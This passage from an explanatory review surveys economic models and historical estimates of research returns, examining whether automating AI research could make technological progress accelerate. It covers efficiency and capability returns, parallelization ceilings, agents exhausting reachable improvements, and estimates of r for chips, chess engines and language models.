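New tasks and lower profits could make the outcome worse. Research creates new tasks, and if people have to do them at first, the human share shrinks more slowly than a list of today's tasks would suggest. Trammell and Korinek accept this but add that people have a finite set of abilities, so a machine that matched all of them could do the new tasks too. In a second model from Aghion and colleagues, an invention needs a machine step and then a human step. Faster machines bring forward the next invention, which makes the current one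 obsolete sooner. Firms then have less reason to pay for the human step, so partial automation can slow growth.

A task can remain a bottleneck even after a machine takes it over if the machine cannot improve at it. Computation has become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits.

### When progress speeds up automation

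Clancy's rate of 2.3% a year is fixed, so machines take over tasks at that pace regardless of how fast technology improves. But better technology presumably lets machines take over the next task, and if so, faster progress also means faster automation.

Suppose the human share of tasks shrinks by μ percent for each 1% rise in the level of technology. The pace of automation a is then μg. Substituting this into the growth formula gives

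g = (λn/β) × 1/(1 − r_C), where r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

This is the formula for fully automated research with r_C in place of r. Once r_C reaches 1, no steady rate exists, and growth can accelerate even though people still do some of the tasks at all times.

The formula assumes there is always enough machine labour for the tasks machines can do. Tadepalli drops that assumption. In his model, the numbers of researchers and computer chips are fixed, and only AI software improves. He asks whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, and he distinguishes two kinds of improvement.

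In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output that AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing. These definitions differ slightly from everyday use. An AI that writes better code with the same amount of computing has become more efficient, but it becomes more capable only when it can do a task it couldn't do before.

Better efficiency cannot keep growth accelerating if AI's capabilities stop improving. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a laboratory. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour raises research capacity to at most 5.9 times what the researchers could do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Growth eventually slows in both cases because the limit is fixed and ideas keep getting harder to find.

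Better AI capability also fails to sustain growth if efficiency doesn't improve. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. As AI goes from being able to do none of the tasks to half of them, research capacity doubles, because the laboratory can now use all of its people and all of its chips. Capability beyond half adds nothing, because the total is still 2,000 researchers' worth of work, and spreading the chips over more tasks leaves less computing for each. Efficiency gains increase the effective number of AI researchers, as population growth increases the number of human ones.

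Acceleration therefore needs both of these to be above 1:

- efficiency returns, r_E = λη/β, where η is the percentage gain in efficiency for each 1% rise in technology
- capability returns, r_C, as defined above

Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Capability returns are the number of times the human-imposed ceiling doubles. The lower of the two eventually determines growth, so high returns of one kind cannot make up for low returns of the other.

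Growth can accelerate in this model even though people always keep some share of the tasks. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling rises 5.9-fold each time the human share halves, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%. If this rise more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and AI labour keeps up, the next halving comes sooner. Aghion and colleagues found no acceleration under partial automation because they assumed that machines advance on a fixed timetable.

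However, the difference is a little smaller than it sounds. The human share has to keep shrinking by the same factor, from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, and in the accelerating case it gets arbitrarily close to zero in finite time. If AI could never do the last 1% of research tasks, the ceiling would stop rising, though at σ = 0.61 it would by then be about 130,000 times the human-only level, so an enormous amount could change first.

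### What recent data suggest

Nobody can observe the level of AI technology directly, but under steady growth both returns equal ratios of measurable growth rates. To calculate the returns for efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of research effort. He averages four estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and uses staff growth at leading AI laboratories to estimate that research effort grows about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors gives returns of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling required for acceleration.

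He measures capability by the time horizon, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Since 2023 the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing. To estimate how much research work a longer horizon covers, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and he fits a curve to the lengths of METR's tasks. On that curve, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the horizon doubles. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

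Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations at random from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of the draws, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The draws came from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and different reasonable ranges would give a different share.

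He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

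When the conditions are only narrowly met, growth accelerates more slowly than the word "explosion" suggests. With returns of 1.07, the growth rate eventually rises by only about 5% for each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, so it would take about 14 doublings for the growth rate to double. If efficiency returns were about 6% lower, growth would not accelerate at all.

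### How much depends on the assumptions

Small choices about the data change the efficiency result. Tadepalli's average gives half its weight to an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Using that estimate alone would raise efficiency returns to about 1.4. Using another of the four estimates, which counts only improvements that help at any scale of computing, would give 0.1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside support for the average. It reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is also about 2.5-fold a year. But that figure covers only training, and the supply of AI researchers depends on the cost of running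 a model.

The denominator, the growth rate of research input, is just as open to dispute. Staff at the leading laboratories may have more than doubled each year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year. Dividing by that slower rate would put efficiency returns above 4, while counting the computing that laboratories use for experiments as a research input would lower them to 0.8. The staff figures also mostly start in late 2022, whereas the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

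The model's omission of experiments is a larger problem than the choice of denominator. The model includes computing only as the means of running AI researchers, but AI research also uses large amounts of it to train models and test ideas. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no spare chips for their experiments would therefore face no shortage in the model. Tadepalli acknowledges this, and describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. The model could also understate AI's contribution, because it treats AI with better judgement than any human about which questions to pursue only as more efficient at one task.

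Capability returns look safer at 3.45, but the estimate is based on little data. Tadepalli fits a Pareto tail, in which each doubling of task length cuts the share of work in longer tasks by the same proportion. He estimates it from 96 tasks with measured human times. Only 15 of them take longer than four hours and none takes longer than 18.5 hours, while real research includes projects that take months.

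The exponent, which determines how much more work machines can take over with each doubling of the horizon, is 0.52 when the fit starts at one hour, 0.73 at two hours and 1.31 at four. If the tail were truly Pareto, the starting point shouldn't matter much. Long tasks may really be that rare, or METR's suite may contain too few of them, since timing skilled people is expensive and some tasks had an eight-hour limit. With the lowest exponent, capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead, so that no task can make up for another, has almost the same effect. Either change alone leaves capability returns above 1, but both together lower them to about 0.5.

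The length of a task is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Choosing a research question might take an afternoon and still be harder for an AI than a week of programming. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which makes them easier to hand over to an AI than much real research. If the time horizon grows more slowly on messier work, the calibration overstates how fast the human share is shrinking.

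Tadepalli also assumes that the elasticities, η and μ, stay constant as technology advances, but Cunningham and colleagues allow them to change. In their framework, a 1% gain in algorithms affects the speed of further progress by changing how hard the next improvement is to find and by making AI better at finding it. Progress accelerates only if these two effects add up to more than 1%. Both can weaken over time, for example if AI agents lack the judgement to choose good experiments or if high-quality data run short. AI progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

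Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, their rough estimate of the actual gain per point is around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been increasing. This is compatible with Tadepalli's 1.07, because his condition describes where growth ends up once AI does most of the research, while they estimate the strength of the feedback now, when people still do a large part of it.

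The form of the equations also affects how extreme the outcome can be. In Tadepalli's model, any self-sustaining acceleration reaches infinite technology in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this happens because the speed of progress is written as a power of the technology level, A, so each tenfold rise in A multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. If the speed of progress is instead proportional to A log A, each tenfold rise adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. Growth still accelerates without end, but technology stays finite at every date.

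Ord also points out that models like these mostly describe what he calls a labour explosion, in which AI researchers of the same quality become cheaper and more numerous. Progress might be faster if the AI also became more intelligent. But for technology to reach infinity in finite time, the duration of each round of improvement would have to fall towards zero. If building and training the next AI model always took at least a month, technology would remain finite at every date, however large the gain from each new model.

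## Why more machines may not mean faster research

In the idea production function, enough research effort can make technology advance at any speed. Even with a duplication penalty of λ = 0.5, having ten thousand times as many researchers immediately makes progress a hundred times as fast.

Trammell finds this implausible. His example is a factory where engineers are trying to produce robots faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Someone has to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and the result affects what is worth trying next. Suppose the doubling takes six rounds of two weeks each. A larger team can try more ideas per round, which might save a round or two, but it can't start the second round before the first has ended. An accurate simulator of the production line would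 help more, because engineers could test many changes at the same time.

### A ceiling on useful effort

The simulator is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide a project, work on the parts simultaneously and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are another example. Effective research effort is the smaller of the raw effort, R, and the most effort that current parallelization technology can put to use, P. P can rise. For example, once better robots exist, engineers might rebuild the whole factory much more quickly.

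Trammell thinks the ceiling has seldom mattered in the past, because researchers were usually scarcer than ways of using them. Automation could reverse this, and the outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If P rises at least as fast as research effort, the ordinary result survives, and growth is explosive when r is above 1.
- If P rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
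- If P rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

The idea production function gives a simple version of the dividing line, though Trammell's own model is more general. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and a 1% improvement in algorithms lets them run 1% more AI researchers. Let P rise by κ (kappa) percent for each 1% rise in technology. Once research effort has reached the ceiling,

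g ∝ A^(λκ−β)

and growth accelerates only if κ is above β/λ, which is 1/r. The table shows the case of λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that r = 2. The ceiling limits research from the start whenever κ is below 1, and the first doubling of technology takes one period.

| κ | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 71% as long | infinite technology after 3.4 periods |
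| 0.6 | 93% as long | infinite technology after 15 periods |
| 0.5 | the same | steady growth |
| 0.3 | 15% longer | growth keeps slowing |

Progress can become much faster even if it doesn't keep accelerating. If the ceiling starts at 100 times the research effort on the day of full automation, growth accelerates until effort reaches the ceiling. With κ = 1/r, the growth rate has by then risen by a factor of 100^λ, which is 100 for λ = 1 and 10 for λ = 0.5, and it stays at that level.

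The ceiling also limits what we can conclude from historical data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from such data that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. An r below 1 rules out an explosion with or without a ceiling, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that one would happen, because the data come from a period when researchers were the scarce input. If r is only slightly above 1, an explosion requires the ceiling to rise almost as fast as the supply of AI labour. At the efficiency returns of 1.07 that Tadepalli estimates, P would have to rise by at least 0.93% for each 1% rise in that supply.

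### Why a laboratory can't run every experiment at once

Trammell argues that an AI laboratory could not escape the ceiling by buying enough chips to try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. This argument rules out only blind search, which nobody proposes. More practically, he points out that a training run is partly a chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. More chips let a laboratory run more chains side by side, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, shorten each chain.

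The other constraint is coordination. *Coordination frictions and economic growth* (Gabrovski, 2023) models firms that choose among a limited number of research projects without consulting one another. As a result, some possible innovations never happen and growth is lower. The loss can be large. If 1,000 researchers each pick at random from 1,000 equally promising projects, about 370 projects will have no one working on them.

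AI researchers may avoid much of this waste. New copies can start with the same weights and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education or onboarding. They also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects the switch from human to machine researchers to cause a large, one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. In the model above, this increase raises the starting height of the ceiling. If κ is at or below 1/r, acceleration still stops, but later.

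Copies of one model also share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, but he calls today's lack of variety a severe limitation.

There is some sign that AI is already narrowing research. Hao and colleagues, cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), found that natural scientists who adopt AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the volume of topics studied has shrunk by 4.63%. This is only indirect evidence about teams of agents, because it concerns people using AI tools, and the most productive scientists may adopt them first. In the *Bridging Distant Ideas* model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it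 also helps rivals, so each new product earns profits for a shorter time. Beyond a certain level of automation, this competition can lead firms to switch from radical projects to incremental ones. Total growth may still rise, because the smaller innovations arrive more often.

Machines could also become better researchers without becoming more numerous. *TasteVal* (2026) measures research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, in AI systems and human experts. It expresses taste as a multiplier on the computing used for experiments. At the recent rate, the multiplier doubles for every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, each doubling took about 8 points under the parameters used for comparison. Using 4.6 instead raises from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate.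 This calculation also depends on an assumption about the parts of taste that *TasteVal* doesn't measure.

A doubling every 4.6 points is a gain of about 15% per point, roughly what Cunningham and colleagues say self-sustaining acceleration requires. But the gain applies only to spending on experiments that AI directs, so if that is half of all research spending, better taste supplies about half the required gain. Better taste does have an advantage over more agents, because a laboratory can use it without having to coordinate any extra ones.

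### Agents that run out of improvements

Trammell's ceiling limits how many researchers can work at once. A different limit would remain even if agents coordinated perfectly and had unlimited time. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares improving an algorithm to picking apples. The agent is a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the low branches, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree.

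A person and a robot who have each picked four apples have the same score, but the robot has stripped the low branches while the person has picked from all over the tree. The idea production function cannot represent the difference, because A is a single number in which shallow and deep improvements count alike. The apple-picking model uses two numbers, one for the improvements left within the agent's reach and one for those beyond it. The share still to be found is

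b e^(−pH−qM) + (1−b) e^(−pH)

where b is the share of improvements that the agent can reach, H and M are spending on people and on agents, and p and q are the rates at which each finds improvements.

Suppose agents can reach only b = 20% of the possible improvements. For every $10,000 spent, people find about 1% of the remaining improvements, and agents find about 10% of the remaining ones they can reach. After $50,000 is spent on each group, agents have found 8% of the total and people 5%. At about $185,000 each, both groups have found the same share. At $1 million each, people have found 63%, while agents have found almost all of the 20% they can reach.

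A laboratory with these numbers does best to spend its first $81,000 on agents and everything after that on people. By then the agents have discovered a little over half of the improvements they can find, reducing the stock of unfound improvements by 11%, and another dollar does as much good spent on people as on agents. People then go on finding 1% of the remainder for every $10,000, the same rate as before. The agents have moved the laboratory ahead without making its progress permanently faster. When a stronger model arrives that can find more of the improvements, the laboratory jumps ahead again.

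In practice the jumps would probably blur together, because developers release models often and keep improving the software around them, and because AI also helps people with their own work. A human discovery can also create new improvements for agents to find. For example, an unusual new neural network design comes with dozens of settings that nobody has tuned yet. The basic model leaves this effect out, and to that extent it undervalues agents working alongside people.

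### What a week of human work means here

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to frontier algorithms worth about one week of a professional's work. To express an agent's ability in human time, they find the point at which a person's progress overtakes the agent's when both have spent the same amount. In the example above, that point is $185,000 worth of work.

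Running the agent twice does not produce two weeks' worth of human work. Suppose a heavily optimised algorithm still has 1,000 possible improvements, a skilled person finds about ten a week, and the agent can find only ten in total. The agent's first run equals a week of human work. Its second run finds nothing, while a person finds about ten more in a second week. How much human work a run is worth also depends on the starting point. An agent that starts with code only people have optimised has much more to find than one that starts where another agent finished.

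The estimate is rough. It rests on an outside researcher's tentative judgement that an AI had made between a few days and slightly more than a week of progress on one task, compared with a strong professional. Elsewhere in the same note, Cunningham and Shetty put the figure at around a month, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. The two figures differ about fourfold, so the estimate supports only a range of days to weeks. It also applies only to the models of that time.

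The evidence for the general pattern is better, though mostly anecdotal. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but many were adjustments to numerical settings, and he didn't regard them as novel research.

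There is a similar contrast in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, whereas Muon, a training method that people developed for the contest, saved 21%. This comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, because Muon dates from October 2024, when a run still took half an hour and there was much more time to save. It would be fairer to compare the AI contributions with human records from the same months.

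### When agents improve their successors

Each jump could lead to another if the algorithm that agents improve is the one that produces the next agents. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, agents have no reach until the field has accumulated a minimum stock of improvements, a point they call the "first useful robot". Unlike the cost threshold, this one depends only on ability. Until then, people do all the work, with diminishing returns. If they find a tenth of the remaining improvements each year, a threshold at half of all improvements takes 6.6 years to reach, and one at 90% takes 22 years.

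After that point, improvements extend the next generation's reach. Progress sustains itself without people only if

f × k > 1

where f is the density of improvements just above the agents' current reach and k is the extra reach that each improvement provides. If 100 new improvements let the next generation find 120 more, the gains keep growing. If they let it find only 80, and those lead to 64, the agents stall after 500 in total. Improvements that people have already made don't extend the agents' reach a second time, so a field that people have searched thoroughly needs a larger k.

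Nobody has measured f, and Cunningham and Shetty call this part of the model a proof of concept. They expect the density to differ between parts of AI development. Prompts and the software around an AI model are cheap to test, so agents can probably find many improvements there. Changes to the main training run are slow and expensive to test at full scale, and may need more careful human thought. The paper's model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could slow agents down well before they run out of improvements.

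### A test with growing teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. The current ceiling is the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far investment can raise that ceiling. The experiment must avoid confusing λ, which captures the losses from working in parallel, with β, which captures the growing difficulty of finding improvements over time.

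The apple-picking model also predicts that progress will level off in this test, but for a different reason: all the agents run out of the same reachable improvements. Varying both the time and the number of agents would help distinguish the two explanations. If ten agents working for a hundred days get much further than a thousand agents working for one day, the large team had a parallelization problem. If both teams stop at the same point, the agents have reached the limit of their ability, and only a stronger model or better supporting software will help.

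A single round of tests would measure the height of the ceiling but not κ, the rate at which the ceiling rises with technology. Estimating κ would require repeating the experiment with several generations of models. It would preferably also cover several problems, since NanoGPT is small and quick to test compared with a frontier training run.

### What a more capable machine is worth

A laboratory that gains little from more machines might still gain from better ones. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much faster research becomes for a fixed budget. (The growth model in the earlier sections is Charles Jones's.) The result depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. The last factor is the elasticity of substitution σ under another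 name, and his main examples correspond to σ = 0.5.

His starting point is that labour receives about two thirds of research spending in the US and other OECD countries, which leaves a third for machines and other inputs. Suppose machines already do half of all research tasks. On these numbers, they must be doing that half at a quarter of what people would cost. Now let machines become k times as productive, and let people keep only a fraction ρ (rho) of the tasks they do today. For σ = 0.5, the speed of progress rises by a factor of

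1 / [(2/3)(1 − ρ/2)/√k + (2/3)ρ]²

The first term in the brackets represents the machine tasks and shrinks as machines improve. The second represents the tasks left to people, and improving the machines does not affect it. If machines become 100 times as productive and take over half of people's tasks, the terms are 0.05 and 0.33, and research goes 6.8 times as fast.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Same productivity | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
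|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

Unlimited productivity at the tasks machines already do would make research only 2.25 times as fast. So would having machines take over every remaining task at today's productivity. Larger speed-ups require machines to become both more productive and usable for more tasks. For a tenfold speed-up, machines would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks people still do, however good they are at them. Machines must also be much cheaper than people for those tasks, since switching at equal cost brings no gain.

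The first row probably overstates AI's effect. Much of the non-labour budget pays for buildings, materials and equipment such as particle accelerators, which better software doesn't replace. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, research becomes 1.44 times as fast, even if AI's ability at those tasks is unlimited. If that speed-up lasted, it would raise productivity growth from 1.8% a year to about 2.6%, and Jones calculates that living standards would then rise about fiftyfold in 150 years, compared with about fifteenfold at 1.8%. But if β is above 0, the boost from a single improvement in AI fades.

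The results are very sensitive to σ. Benjamin Jones takes his value from an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found σ of about 0.5 in the median field. That study looked at how the contributions of different people combine, so applying it to machines is a guess. Jones also argues from experience that although a computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, economics has not sped up nearly as much.

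Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, directly estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research equipment and researchers, at 0.7 to 0.8. They use US data for 1968 to 2019 and measure output by patent applications. With those values, research would speed up 3.9 to 7.6 times if machines became unlimitedly productive at the tasks they already do, compared with 2.25 times if σ is 0.5. The share of human tasks that machines must take over for a tenfold speed-up would fall from about half to somewhere between 5% and 25%. These estimates may be too high for this purpose, because laboratories also gave machines new tasks over the period, which makes equipment look like a better substitute for people than it is at any one time. Even so, the claim that AI must do most research tasks before progress speeds up tenfold depends on σ being close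 to 0.5.

The overall speed-up in research would also vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so AI could take over a large share of the tasks. Drug development needs experiments and trials in animals and people, so even a brilliant machine may change the pace only modestly if it can't run them. Slow fields then hold back the economy a second time, through the effect Baumol described.

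All these multiples describe the immediate effect of a better machine. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that even if extra labour can do only so much in one period, accumulated ideas may still make the same inputs more productive in later periods. The two kinds of model can be combined, using Benjamin Jones's formula for the research effort at each moment and the idea production function for how the resulting ideas affect later research. A laboratory that can work at most 2.25 times as fast this year might therefore still accelerate over time, as in Tadepalli's model.

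## Historical estimates of diminishing returns to research

Whether machine research accelerates depends largely on r, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Economists estimate r by comparing how fast a field's technology improved in the past with how fast its research effort grew. They rely on past data because nobody can observe how hard the next idea will be to find.

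### From growth rates to r

When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the idea production function requires λg_R = βg_A, where g_R is the growth rate of effort and g_A that of technology. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson estimate r for computer algorithms of all kinds. They measure research output using an earlier analysis, in which the median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. No one has counted the people who work on algorithms, so they use US programming jobs and computer science degrees as proxies. From 1970 to 2014, programming jobs grew about 12-fold, master's degrees about 20-fold and bachelor's degrees about 25-fold. Each grew roughly 7% a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives r = 4.

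Changing the stand-in has little effect on r, which is 3.4 using bachelor's degrees and 4.4 using programming jobs, with continuously compounded rates. The choice of algorithm matters far more. Close to half of the algorithm classes hardly improved, which puts their r near 0, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in under a year, which would put theirs at around 10 or more. Eth and Davidson put little trust in the figure of 4.

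The formula also overstates returns when progress is slowing. Suppose technology grows at 2% a year and research effort at 4%, so the formula gives r = 0.5. If the 2% is itself shrinking by a hundredth of its value each year, effort is not growing fast enough to keep up with the rising difficulty. With λ = 1, β must then be 2.5 instead of 2, and r is 0.4. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys statistical methods that use year-to-year changes as well as averages, but few fields have data good enough for them.

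### Chips and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known use of the method. It studies the US economy as a whole and a range of industries, products and firms, including computer chips, crops and medicine. It measures research effort as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. Research productivity is then the growth rate of technology divided by that number. If λ = 1, research productivity equals δA^(−β), so it falls as technology advances whenever β is above 0. The paper finds that research productivity has fallen sharply in every case it examines.

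Chips are their clearest case and the source of the 18-fold rise in research effort that Jones reports. Research effort grew about 7% a year over roughly 40 years, while chip density doubled every two years, which is about 35% a year, continuously compounded. That gives r = 35/7 = 5, or β = 0.2 if λ = 1.

Research productivity in the US economy halves every 13 years, a fall of 5.3% a year, according to a passage Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation* from an earlier version of the study. With the usual economy-wide β of 3.1, this fall corresponds to technology growing at about 1.7% a year, and r is 0.32. The research institute Epoch AI repeated the calculation in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and got a lower r of about 0.25, which is equivalent to a β of 4 if λ = 1.

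Chip research had to double about every ten years to keep up the pace of progress, compared with every 13 years for research across the economy. The difficulty of finding new ideas therefore grew faster per year for chips. β is still much lower for chips because it measures the extra difficulty per doubling of technology, and chip technology doubled about 20 times as often.

Doubling transistor density is also not the same size of step as doubling the whole economy's productivity. If engineers counted progress in quadruplings of transistor density instead of doublings, r for chips would be 2.5 with the same history. Because the technology level A has no natural unit, comparing r across fields is a poor guide to which field is the better place to do research. The value r = 1 has a special meaning only if A measures how much research can be done by machines.

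### Estimates for software

AI software comes closest to meeting that condition. If AI does all AI research and the number of chips is fixed, software that runs twice as efficiently doubles the number of AI researchers. In an example from Eth and Davidson, one AI starts out writing one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each further doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes two months.

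The best data come from computer chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each change adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The researchers used the relation between Elo and computing time to work out how much more computing an older version would need to play equally well. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which Tadepalli converts to a 95% range of 0.53 to 1.12. If the errors are normally distributed, as that range assumes, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the true value is above 1.

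Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. The result of a simple comparison of averages depends heavily on whether the period includes such a jump. Erdil and colleagues instead use a statistical model that allows for both small fluctuations and sudden leaps. They can do this because Stockfish has a long and detailed record.

Other software fields often have data on only one average rate of improvement. Erdil and colleagues start from a broad range of plausible values for r and narrow it using that rate and the number of people publishing in the field. Their central estimates are 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. All are above 1, but none is clearly so. Epoch AI puts more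 weight on chess because the chess data are much better, even though chess engines are less like modern AI than some of the other software is.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended this work to language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers on deep learning and natural language processing. Their central estimate of r is 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, the same approach gives 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09.

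Eth and Davidson combine the earlier software estimates with their own judgement and estimate that r is between 1 and 4. They go above most of the measured values because those values count only efficiency gains from better training. This leaves out gains from better prompting, fine-tuning and supporting software, as well as new software that lets AI do things it could not do before. They think accounting for each of these two omissions could raise r by up to a factor of two.

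| Field | Source | r | Range | β if λ = 1 | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | – | 3.1 | 4.3 times as long |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 | 15% longer |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.8 | 87% as long |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.5 | 72% as long |
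| AI software overall | Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | 0.25–1 | 59% to 100% as long |
| Computer chips | Bloom and colleagues | 5 | – | 0.2 | 57% as long |

The last column assumes that machines do all the research, that λ = 1, and that every doubling of the field's technology doubles the supply of machine researchers. The third assumption is doubtful even for some of the software. For example, the vision data cover only the cost of training a model, not of running it.

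Estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1 because software efficiency and the research effort behind it have both grown very fast, at broadly similar rates, and researchers know neither rate well. There is no theoretical reason to expect r to be close to 1. The computing needed to train a language model to a given level has halved about every eight months, but the 95% range for that figure is 5 to 14 months. Even with perfect data on research effort, this uncertainty would spread estimates of r over a factor of almost three, from about 0.6 to 1.6 if the central estimate were 1.

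### Did researchers or computing produce the gains?

All these estimates cover periods when researchers also had increasing computing power for their experiments. If the extra computing power produced much of the progress, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips will produce less progress than we would expect from the historical r.

Ho and Whitfill use data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025 to show how much r could change when computing is counted as an input alongside staff. In continuously compounded terms, the company's spending on computing grew by about 130% a year and its staff by 85%, while the training efficiency of language models grew by 110%. Counting staff as the only input gives r = 110/85 = 1.3. Computing makes up about two thirds of research spending, so weighting the two inputs by their shares gives total input growth of about 115% a year and lowers r to 0.96.

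Holding computing fixed lowers r much further. If computing accounts for two thirds of research input, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total input by only 26%, and the r that matters for acceleration is a third of the estimate. The OpenAI figure drops to 0.32, and the paper-based estimates drop from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. The same data can therefore support an explosion or rule one out, depending on whether computing is held fixed.

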